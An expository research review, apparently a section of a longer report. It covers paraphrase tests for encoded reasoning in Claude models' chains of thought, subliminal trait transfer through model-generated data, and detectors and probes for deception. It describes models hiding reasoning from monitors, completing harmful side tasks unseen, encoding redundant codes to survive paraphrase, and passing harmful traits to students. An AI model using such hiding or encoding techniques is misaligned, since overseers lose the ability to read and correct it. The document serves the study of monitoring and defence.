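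If the receiving model recognises the audit, it can also spoil the measurement by pretending to gain no more from its own reasoning than the sentinel does. To do this, it would have to guess how well the sentinel performs, so Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once.

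## What have paraphrase tests found in the reasoning of deployed models?

Paraphrase tests have found no sign that Claude models depend on the exact wording of their reasoning when they solve mathematics problems. Anthropic ran these tests on versions of its own models saved during training. The results are little evidence about other subjects, and the tests could have missed a code in the meaning of the text.

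Nobody had planted a code in these models, so the testers had no known message to look for. They tested whether the exact wording helps the models at all. A chain of thought can help a model through its meaning, as notes help a person. It can also help through its wording or format, as when a model writes a numbered list if an intermediate result is odd and a bulleted list if it is even, and later uses that choice as a reminder. Or the text may help only because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. An overseer can follow the reasoning by reading the text only if the help comes from its meaning.

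In an early test, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased models' chains of thought, cut them short or replaced them with filler, and checked whether the answers to multiple-choice questions changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). The answers sometimes changed, according to a summary in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026). Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither the phrasing nor the extra computation alone seemed to explain why the reasoning helped. But developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so a code hidden in the wording seems more likely to arise in these newer models.

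### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Roger tested one such model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in four steps:

1. He took 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning that had led to correct answers, all written by an early checkpoint (a version saved during training).
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. He trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning, on the original texts and another copy on the paraphrases.
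4. Each copy then solved problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, writing its own reasoning as it went. He scored 1,500 answers per copy.

The copy trained on paraphrases never saw the original wording, so it could not learn a code that the paraphraser had erased. If the model needed such a code to solve the problems, this copy should have done worse, but it scored only about 1.4 percentage points lower. Reasoning of either kind raised scores by more than 50 points over answering directly.

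Two controls tested whether any text would have worked as well. One model learned to leave its reasoning empty, and another learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both scored poorly, so the benefit did not come from extra tokens alone.

Roger also trained four weaker base models. They scored much lower, but each did about as well with paraphrases as with originals. This makes it less likely that the strongest model had worked out whatever the paraphrases left out.

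Paraphrasing the texts in separate chunks gave slightly lower scores. The chunked versions had a less consistent style, which may have made them harder to learn from. The comparison is also uneven. Roger discarded about a tenth of the whole-text paraphrases because their length differed from the original's by more than 25%, but did not filter the chunked ones.

In a cruder test, he deleted words at random and trained one of the weaker models on what remained. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for the originals and the paraphrases. If the originals had contained a fragile code, deletion should have lowered their accuracy more, so this is mild evidence against such a code. But the large overall drop suggests that base models learn poorly from damaged text, which could have hidden a small difference.

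The published examples show that the paraphrases were not always faithful. In one, the paraphraser replaced a proposal to double-check a correct calculation with the statement "This is wrong", followed by the check. A model trained on the paraphrases picked up this habit and repeatedly labeled its own steps wrong. The paraphraser also left most equations unchanged and in the same order, so a code based on the choice of equations would have survived.

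### What a small gap can hide

The gap could be small because there was no code, or because the code survived the paraphrase. If the paraphraser consistently swapped numbered and bulleted lists, for example, the copy trained on its output could learn the code in reverse. Roger tried to prevent this by giving the paraphraser rules for standardising the text and by sampling its output at random. If every list becomes a bulleted list, or a coin toss decides the style, the paraphrase no longer shows which style the original used. Neither measure removes a code in the meaning, such as the praise in the loan summaries.

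The gap could also be small because neither copy learned the code. Ten thousand examples may be too few to learn a subtle convention that the original model developed over long reinforcement learning. Both copies would then rely on the meaning and score about the same, even though the original model had used the code. Comparing the copy trained on original texts with the model that wrote them would help, because a copy that scored much lower might have missed something.

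Or the code may have been useful but not necessary. Roger points out that it could have helped the original model discover good ways to reason, which a paraphrase would pass on in plain words. A small gap therefore shows that a model can learn to do well without the original wording, but not that the original model ignored it.

A large gap would be ambiguous too. The paraphraser might have removed a code, damaged the mathematics, or produced a style that is rare in the base model's training data and therefore harder to imitate. Roger asked for common formatting, such as ordinary English and the usual notation for equations, to make the last of these less likely.

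In reply to the objection that the paraphraser might have left a code intact, Roger argued that it must have destroyed at least some of it. Let g be the gap in accuracy and r the share of the code that the paraphraser randomised. If accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, the whole code was worth

E = g/r.

The paraphrases visibly changed much of the wording, so Roger thought it safe to assume that r was at least 20%. With a gap of 1.4 points, the code then contributed at most 7 points, a small part of the 50 or more that reasoning added. A gap of 5 points would raise that limit to 25, about half of the gain from reasoning, and Roger wrote that a gap that large in a future model would worry him a great deal.

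This limit is uncertain, partly because of sampling error. With 1,500 answers per copy, each score has a standard error of about one point. If the two scores were independent, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 4.3 points, which would raise the limit to 21 points. Both copies answered the same questions, which should narrow that range somewhat. Even with a limit of 21 points, most of the benefit would come from the meaning.

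The assumption of proportional damage is more doubtful. Suppose a model writes each hidden bit in three places and the paraphraser has a 20% chance of erasing each copy independently. All three copies would disappear only 0.8% of the time (0.2 cubed), so erasing a fifth of the code would produce a gap of only 0.4 points, even if the code added 50 points of accuracy. The formula would miss such a redundant code, though nothing suggests that Claude used one.

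Roger calls the argument a rough sketch and adds that a few readable steps may account for most of the benefit of reasoning. In that case, accuracy is weak evidence about whether a model can think about something without revealing any of it, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since applied Roger's test to newer models and reported the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with each major model. In the test described in its *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning. Anthropic wrote new instructions for the paraphraser because those in Roger's test more often led to long passages being repeated. It then trained one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and tested both on the 2025 AIME, an American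 mathematics competition. The two copies scored very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its mathematical reasoning.

The test set was small. The two 2025 AIME papers have 30 questions in total, so if Anthropic used both, its 16 attempts per question produced 480 answers per version. The margin of error for the gap could then be as large as 6 points in either direction, depending on how consistently the models answered each question. With a margin that large, the test could not rule out the 5-point gap that Roger said would worry him.

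Anthropic repeated the test twice that spring with about 9,000 texts, the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 both report very similar scores with originals and paraphrases. In all three cases, Anthropic took the texts from a checkpoint rather than the finished model because the test takes a lot of resources. It argues that a code would emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning was done by then.

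Anthropic's next three *System Cards* (2026) have no section on this test in their tables of contents. They cover Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September). Anthropic may still have continued to run the test.

The June card instead reports other tests of whether people can monitor the reasoning. One checks whether a model that answers a question correctly also writes down a method known to lead to that answer. Mythos 5 did about as well on this as other recent Claude models. Another measures how well a model can control its reasoning text when told, for instance, to avoid certain words. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. A model that can choose its words freely while still solving the problem has one of the skills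 needed to encode its reasoning, although avoiding a word when told to is not itself encoded reasoning.

Newer models may also be harder to test by paraphrase. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A paraphraser is more likely to misunderstand such text and change its meaning, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing would be harder to attribute to a hidden code.

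### Thoughts that never reach the text

Even a perfect paraphrase test would examine only what a model writes down. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that the model may not always mention what a monitor would want to know, even though it probably doesn't encode its reasoning.

The same card describes an experiment in which models had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded about 4 to 5% of the time, against 0 to 3% for Opus 4.6. With long reasoning, it did better because it left the side task out of its text. Paraphrasing would have removed nothing, since the text really was about the main task.

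Anthropic examined Opus 4.8 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic calls this result preliminary and does not trust the exact rate.

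The autoencoder's decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the description. As with a chain of thought, the description might help through its meaning or through some quirk of wording. Rewording the descriptions before the decoder uses them would help to show which.

### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

Roger's method tests a newly trained copy. A more direct test interrupts the original model after each paragraph, replaces the paragraph with a paraphrase, and lets the model continue. The paraphrase would remove any code in the wording before the model could use it. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed this as a defence against encoded reasoning.

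The interruptions themselves can distract the model. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked a model to put its thoughts into marked blocks but did not paraphrase them, and accuracy on MATH fell by 7%. That drop is several times the gap in his main experiment. A tester who had paraphrased the blocks and compared the result with ordinary reasoning could easily have mistaken the effect of the blocks for evidence of encoded reasoning.

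The comparison should therefore be between blocks with and without paraphrase. This comparison still doesn't control for the unfamiliar style of the paraphrases. The model may also start to imitate that style, so the paraphraser rewrites text that already resembles its own output. Small errors can also build up over a long solution.

In discussing the experiment, Roger suggested training the model on reasoning divided into blocks, some of them paraphrased, so that the test would be familiar to the model. But this could teach the model a code that survives the paraphraser, as happened with the agents in *Despite Instructions*. Training on blocks without paraphrasing them avoids that risk, but the paraphraser's style would still be unfamiliar to the model.

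### A score for paraphrasability

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper measurement that needs no retraining. They let a model write its reasoning and its answer, and record the probability p that the model gives to that answer. Then they paraphrase the reasoning and record the new probability p′ of the same answer. With a = −log p and b = −log p′, the paraphrasability score is

(a − b)/(a + b).

A score near zero means that the paraphrase made little difference. A score close to −1 means that the answer became far less likely.

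The score can exaggerate small changes when the model is confident. If the probability of an answer falls from 99% to 95%, the score is −0.67. If it falls from 50% to 10%, which matters far more in practice, the score is only −0.54. A single score is therefore hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues compare each trained model's scores with the same model's scores before that training.

They combine this score with two others, one from removing the reasoning and one from replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. These interventions resemble Roger's empty and counting controls. The table shows how each should affect the probability of the answer.

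| Kind of reasoning | Removed | Paraphrased | Replaced with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Encoded in the wording | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Done internally while the model writes filler | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Written to justify an answer already chosen | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, to reason in each of these ways on three kinds of puzzle. For the encoded version, they used a fixed codebook to replace numbers and important words in 5,000 solutions per puzzle. The paraphrasability score distinguished this version from one trained on ordinary reasoning. A second paraphraser from another company gave similar scores.

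The signal was clearest early in training and later faded, most visibly on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues had trouble teaching the model to use the code while keeping its accuracy high. Rewriting the coded reasoning does little harm if it wasn't helping the model much. They recommend measuring the score throughout training, because a single late measurement could miss the code.

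These codes were also easy to catch because the prompts contained the codebook and the text looked strange. A worrying code would have no published key and would look normal. The codebooks also disguised numbers, probably including the answer where the reasoning stated it.

That last point matters because ordinary reasoning often ends by stating the answer, and a faithful paraphrase keeps it. The model can then copy the answer, even if it originally needed a code earlier in the text to find that answer. Roger's test avoids this weakness because each trained copy has to reach the answer through its own reasoning. Paraphrasing during reasoning also avoids it.

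### How hard a code is to learn

How reassuring the negative results are depends partly on how likely a code was in the first place. Models can learn simple codes, as the experiments with election years and loan summaries showed, but the researchers chose those codes and trained the models to use them. Liu and colleagues found it hard to keep the model accurate even with a codebook in the prompt.

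A model in reinforcement learning would usually have to invent its code. Using a numbered list to signal odd results, for example, brings no reward until the model also learns to read the list that way, and reading it that way is useless until the model writes such lists consistently. The model can already write and read ordinary words, so a code has little to offer when plain reasoning works.

Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can favour disguising useful content over removing it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Skaf and colleagues as evidence that such pressure can produce encoded reasoning.

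Anthropic tries to avoid such pressure, but a technical error made the reward depend on Opus 4.6's reasoning text in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Anthropic reports that these episodes came disproportionately late in training and all involved requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. So few episodes may have had no effect, but if they taught the model to disguise something, a test on mathematics problems would be a poor way to find it.

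For mathematics, then, there was probably little to find, so the similar scores are unsurprising. They don't show how well the test would detect a code if one existed. To measure that, a tester could write a known code into the 10,000 original texts, confirm that a model trained on them learns to use it, and then see how far accuracy falls when another copy of the model is trained on the paraphrases.

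## Do traits hidden in training data survive rewriting by another model?

Some hidden traits survive rewriting, depending on the data that carries them. A trait in ordinary prose can survive paraphrase by another model, but one in lists of numbers depends heavily on the model that wrote them, and new lists from a model without the trait do not pass it on. Nobody can find such a trait by reading one output, because it shows only in the behaviour of a model trained on thousands of them.

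### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the main experiment, which went roughly as follows:

1. A base model receives a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
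3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the base model did. The usual control, a student trained on number lists from a teacher with no such prompt, shows how much of a change comes from training on numbers in general.

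Harmful traits can pass in the same way. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model an "evil" system prompt and had it write unrelated data. Student models gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time when trained on 10,000 examples and 33.7% when trained on 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control.

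### Why the base model matters

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, show how numbers can move a student towards a trait. They represent the trait as a vector Δ, which they add to the teacher's internal activations, and the student has to learn this vector from the teacher's numbers. If Δ is small, the student's first training step points along

FΔ − noise,

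where the matrix F measures how strongly each internal direction affects the probabilities of the next token. Leaving the noise aside, the overlap between this step and the trait is ΔᵀFΔ, which is never negative because F is an average of squared effects. A student that learns to predict the teacher's numbers therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the data is about.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a real system prompt works in much the same way. The prompt "You love cats" acts on a model much like one added vector, and the student learns a similar one. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared.

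A different base model represents cats along different internal directions, so training it on the same numbers need not move it towards cats. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer in such cases. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this in finer detail on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. It measured the share of students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. By chance, this share would rarely exceed about 4%.

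| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
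| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is weak, and numbers that push one model towards owls have no visible effect on most students. This suggests that the effect depends mostly on how the numbers relate to the model that wrote them.

Traits passed between different models much more reliably when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled text, with transfer in 26 of 30 model pairs. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which mean the same thing to both models. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from training in a related test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, so what crossed between models was evidently carried by meaning.

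### How little one list contains

No single list needs to contain a readable message, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the number 87 makes up 1% of the base model's numbers and 1.2% of an owl-loving teacher's. A list of ten numbers then contains 0.12 instances of 87 on average instead of 0.10, so a reader can learn almost nothing from one list. The formula for how much text a watermark detector needs also applies here, and it gives about 39,600 numbers, or nearly 4,000 lists, for an expected score of 4.

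The experiments show a similar need for data. Dong and colleagues tested 16 animals and checked whether the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other. It did for 2 of the 16 with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. With little data, a teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that favoured lions. For the same amount of training, more distinct examples gave a stronger trait, so repeating a small set was less effective than adding new examples.

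Chen and colleagues traced this need for data to the randomness of sampling. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists when it had the teacher's full probabilities, but it still fell well short after tens of thousands of lists of sampled numbers. New answers to old prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, so the extra data helped mainly by averaging out noise.

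Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. Then they took lists from the unbiased base model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those frequencies. Pythia students trained on these lists still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect, although no list had a pattern linking one number to the next. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%.

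Larger chat models gave a different result. The effect dropped sharply when Cloud and colleagues, and later Schrodi and colleagues, shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. In those models, the signal seems to depend mostly on which number the teacher produced in a particular context.

Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to what they call *divergence tokens*. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Excluding them from training removed most of the effect. Each one is still an ordinary number, and finding it requires a comparison with what another teacher would have written there.

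### Paraphrasing each sample

It is hard to define a faithful paraphrase of a random list. If the list's meaning is the exact numbers, the paraphraser has to copy them, along with the trait. If its meaning is only "ten random numbers", the paraphraser can write any ten random numbers, which amounts to regeneration.

Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts but left the teacher's answers unchanged, and less of the trait reached the student. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried the same method as a defence when the answers were written solutions to mathematics problems, but students still acquired the trait in many of their tests. Because both studies kept the teacher's original answers, neither shows whether the trait would survive paraphrasing them. Changing the prompts may have weakened transfer only because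 the answers no longer followed the context in which the teacher had chosen them.

Gisler and colleagues reversed the usual test by making the paraphraser the source of the trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about a software update. A second model kept only the paraphrases it rated almost perfectly faithful. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of these, chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for the three other animals, though one of these smaller gains was not statistically significant.

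The effect was nearly as strong, at 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins and the paraphrases kept the insults. The trait therefore passed through the wording even though the meaning was hostile to dolphins. The vocabulary contained no obvious clues either. For example, "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones.

A developer who paraphrases training data to clean it could thus add a trait by accident. The risk is greatest if the paraphraser shares a base model with the student, so a paraphraser from another model family is safer. The judges may have missed subtle differences in meaning, since no human checked the paraphrases systematically.

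In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a trait passed between model families even after another model had paraphrased every sample. This may be because different models learn from much the same human text, so wording, framing or tone that suggests something to one model is likely to suggest it to another. Gisler and colleagues point out that prose can retain associations with the trait after filtering, and Tang and colleagues note that prose can convey far more meaning than numbers.

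If this is right, the trait survived for the same reason the praise in the loan summaries did. Shared associations would also explain why number lists mostly fail to pass traits between model families, since different models share fewer associations with a number like 87 than with a phrase.

### Having another model write the data afresh

The neutral teacher in these experiments serves as a regeneration test. It answers the same kind of prompts without having the trait, and students trained on its answers do not acquire the trait. Blank and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the internal change in these students barely aligned with the trait's direction. The prompts alone therefore do not supply the trait. A neutral model from another family should give the same result unless it has the trait itself.

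When the original teacher writes new lists, the trait should return, though not always at the same strength. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the random seed used to generate the lists affected the result much more than the training seed. A tester should therefore regenerate the whole dataset several times.

### Ten generations of students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts when each student model becomes the next teacher. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each copy wrote number lists to train a fresh copy of the base model, which then wrote lists to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

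The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. If every generation had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth would have mentioned owls in only about 0.3% of answers. The tenth generation's activations were also still shifted from the base model in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers, by about 58% as much as the teacher's.

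Each student had access only to the previous model's numbers, so no generation could add information about the original trait. But every student had the same base model, which is the most favourable case for transfer. The trait might decay much faster if the model family alternated between generations.

The figures also come from chains with favorable starting conditions. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' answers passed the numbers-only filter. Across eight teachers trained in the same way, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a chain whose teacher wrote mostly words, too few number lists remained after filtering, and the trait disappeared.

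Testing behaviour alone could also have missed the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet their activations were still shifted towards the trait on every question. They then added the students' average shift to the untrained base model, also without a system prompt, and it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The students had evidently kept the trait but no longer showed it without the system prompt.

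Nief and colleagues likewise found that subliminal learning mostly vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They consider it an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

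### Related and unknown traits

A student may also acquire a trait similar to its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in each of several categories, then measured how much every trait in the category gained. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. When the teacher loved vermilion, the student was typically over 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", though from a very low starting point. It was only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion", so a test for vermilion alone would have detected almost no change.

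A student sometimes learns the teacher's topic but not its attitude toward that topic. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the base model. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

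These results make it harder to know what to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method that does not require knowing the trait. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the base model. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills learned will vary with the task. The method estimates the trait's direction as

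û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S describes how the changes vary between datasets. If the directions vary independently, this divides each one's average by its variance. Suppose that the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and a skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 9. The skill dominates the plain average by 5 to 1, but after the division the trait dominates by 45 to 1.

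This is a form of regeneration, since the tester changes the task and looks for what stays the same. Egan and colleagues estimated the trait's direction in the weights from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on a tenth task. The model lost its animal preference but kept its performance on the task. Moving the weights far along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so someone who did not know the trait could discover it.

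The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to check what the direction does. Egan and colleagues also used the same system prompt for every task. A trait that appears only under certain conditions, as a backdoor does, might vary too much between datasets for the method to find.

### Traces of watermarks

Watermarks can also pass from training data into a model, but their owner knows what to look for. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the student. According to Vo and colleagues, the trace is too weak for a standard detector, but a purpose-built test can find it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives a p-value below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

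As with the number lists, a single training text may contain too little of the signal to detect. But a secret key defines a watermark's pattern, so the trace should not depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The student only needs to learn a slight preference for certain tokens after certain others.

Paraphrasing the training text should weaken the trace by breaking up those pairs. The owner could still tell that the dataset came from watermarked text by pooling thousands of paraphrases, but a student model trained on them might learn too little of the watermark to show a trace.

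Later training can remove what a student model has learned. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), students learned to write watermarked text themselves but lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Watermarks that distort the text less took many more examples to learn.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead put the watermark in the meaning of the text, by adding passages about an invented entity to the training data. A model trained on these passages memorises the entity's attributes, and does so more strongly when there are more passages, longer passages or a wider range of attributes. Like SemTrace's factual marks, this watermark should survive a faithful paraphrase by any model. Unlike a trait hidden in a list of numbers, it is also readable in a single passage, although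 a reader would have to know that the entity does not exist to recognise it.

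## Does deception survive paraphrase and resampling?

A false claim survives a faithful paraphrase because it is part of the meaning. When the model generates a new answer to the same prompt, the claim reappears only as often as the model tends to make it. Neither test directly shows whether the model meant to deceive. Many automatic detectors don't show this either, because they respond to the style or setting in which false statements usually appear.

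### The claim, the intention and the style

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common definition of lying, under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. Whether a sentence is a lie therefore depends on what the model believes, which the sentence doesn't contain. A mistaken model and a lying one can write the same sentence, so rewording it can't show whether the model lied.

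A text can also mislead without stating anything false. Suppose that a heater company tested 100 units and 20 overheated. A customer asks whether the heater is safe, and the company's chatbot, which has the test report, replies:

> We cannot entirely rule out that a unit might, in theory, overheat.

A paraphraser shortens this to "A unit can overheat." The paraphrase keeps the claim but drops the hedging that made a common fault sound remote, which removes most of the misleading effect. How likely a fault sounds is part of what the sentence means, so the paraphraser changed the meaning. A tester who compared only the claims would call the paraphrase faithful and wrongly conclude that the deception lay in the wording. "Overheating is a remote possibility" would have been more faithful and just as misleading. Dropping a hedge can also create a falsehood, as when "early results suggest that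 the heater is safe" becomes "the heater is safe".

### Fake news in another style

The clearest evidence that detectors rely on style comes from fake news detection. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. They tested 13 detectors on political news (PolitiFact), celebrity gossip (GossipCop) and a collection of articles from reliable and unreliable sites (LUN). The table gives F1 scores for a typical detector based on the language model RoBERTa and for their own detector, SheepDog. Random guessing would score about 50%.

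| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4% | 76.2% | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| GossipCop | 74.1% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| LUN | 82.1% | 52.5% | 93.0% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa's near-total failure on LUN suggests that it had learned to recognise the writing style of unreliable sites. SheepDog's training included versions of each article in several tones, all with the same label, so tone was no longer a useful cue. Trained without these versions, it scored only 53.3% on the restyled LUN articles.

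Plain paraphrase harms detectors less, since it doesn't deliberately swap the two styles. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) tested 17 detectors on real and fake news about COVID-19. The F1 score of a detector based on BERT fell from 93.0% to between 87.7% and 92.2%, depending on the paraphraser. On LIAR, a set of politicians' statements with six grades of truth, the same detector scored 23.2% before paraphrase and 23.8 to 25.1% after, but the initial score was so low that paraphrase could do little further harm.

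The COVID-19 result does not establish that the detectors use meaning, because a simple model that only counts words scored 92.1% on the original texts and 86.6 to 90.2% on the paraphrases. Word counts cannot establish whether a claim is true, so this model must have relied on topics and vocabulary that happened to be more common in one kind of news. A paraphrase keeps much of both. SheepDog may also rely partly on such associations. A detector can therefore use a text's content without detecting whether its claims are true.

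Das and Dodge also found that some paraphrases changed the sentiment of a text even though they scored as very similar to the original on an automatic measure. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from altered content.

### Probes under rewording

A *probe* is a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activations instead of its text. If those activations reflect what the model believes, a probe could in principle distinguish a lie from a mistake.

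Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on cases where a model handles a lie without deceiving anyone. In one, an injured athlete who wants to play tells his coach that his ankle is "100% better", and the user asks the model to paraphrase the line. The model writes that the ankle "has made a huge improvement". In other cases, the model translated a lie, recited one as an actor or answered sarcastically. The probes often flagged these responses as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues count the flags as false alarms because the model did not intend to deceive. Someone looking for false statements, whatever their purpose, might count many of the flags as correct.

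Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on the same answers after different prompts. They collected true answers from models in their ordinary role and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the model was asked to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it.

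The table gives the AUC for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe consistently ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same prompt for both | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
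| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements of fact | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements of fact, plus wrong answers given on instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes had evidently learned to associate obedience with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last one to avoid this, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, although the researchers expect that other misleading cues remain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that distinguished honest from deceptive instructions even when the model's response made no claim that could be true or false.

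Two other studies changed the wording itself. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the copies' activations almost perfectly, but the same probes did barely better than chance on paraphrased questions, so the signal depended heavily on phrasing.

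Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes after each alteration, as Sun and colleagues did with their classifiers. On simple statements of fact, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish tended to lower the AUC, with larger drops for text less like ordinary training text. The same happened with questions the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop. An ordinary paraphrase should lower the AUC less, since it usually produces ordinary sentences.

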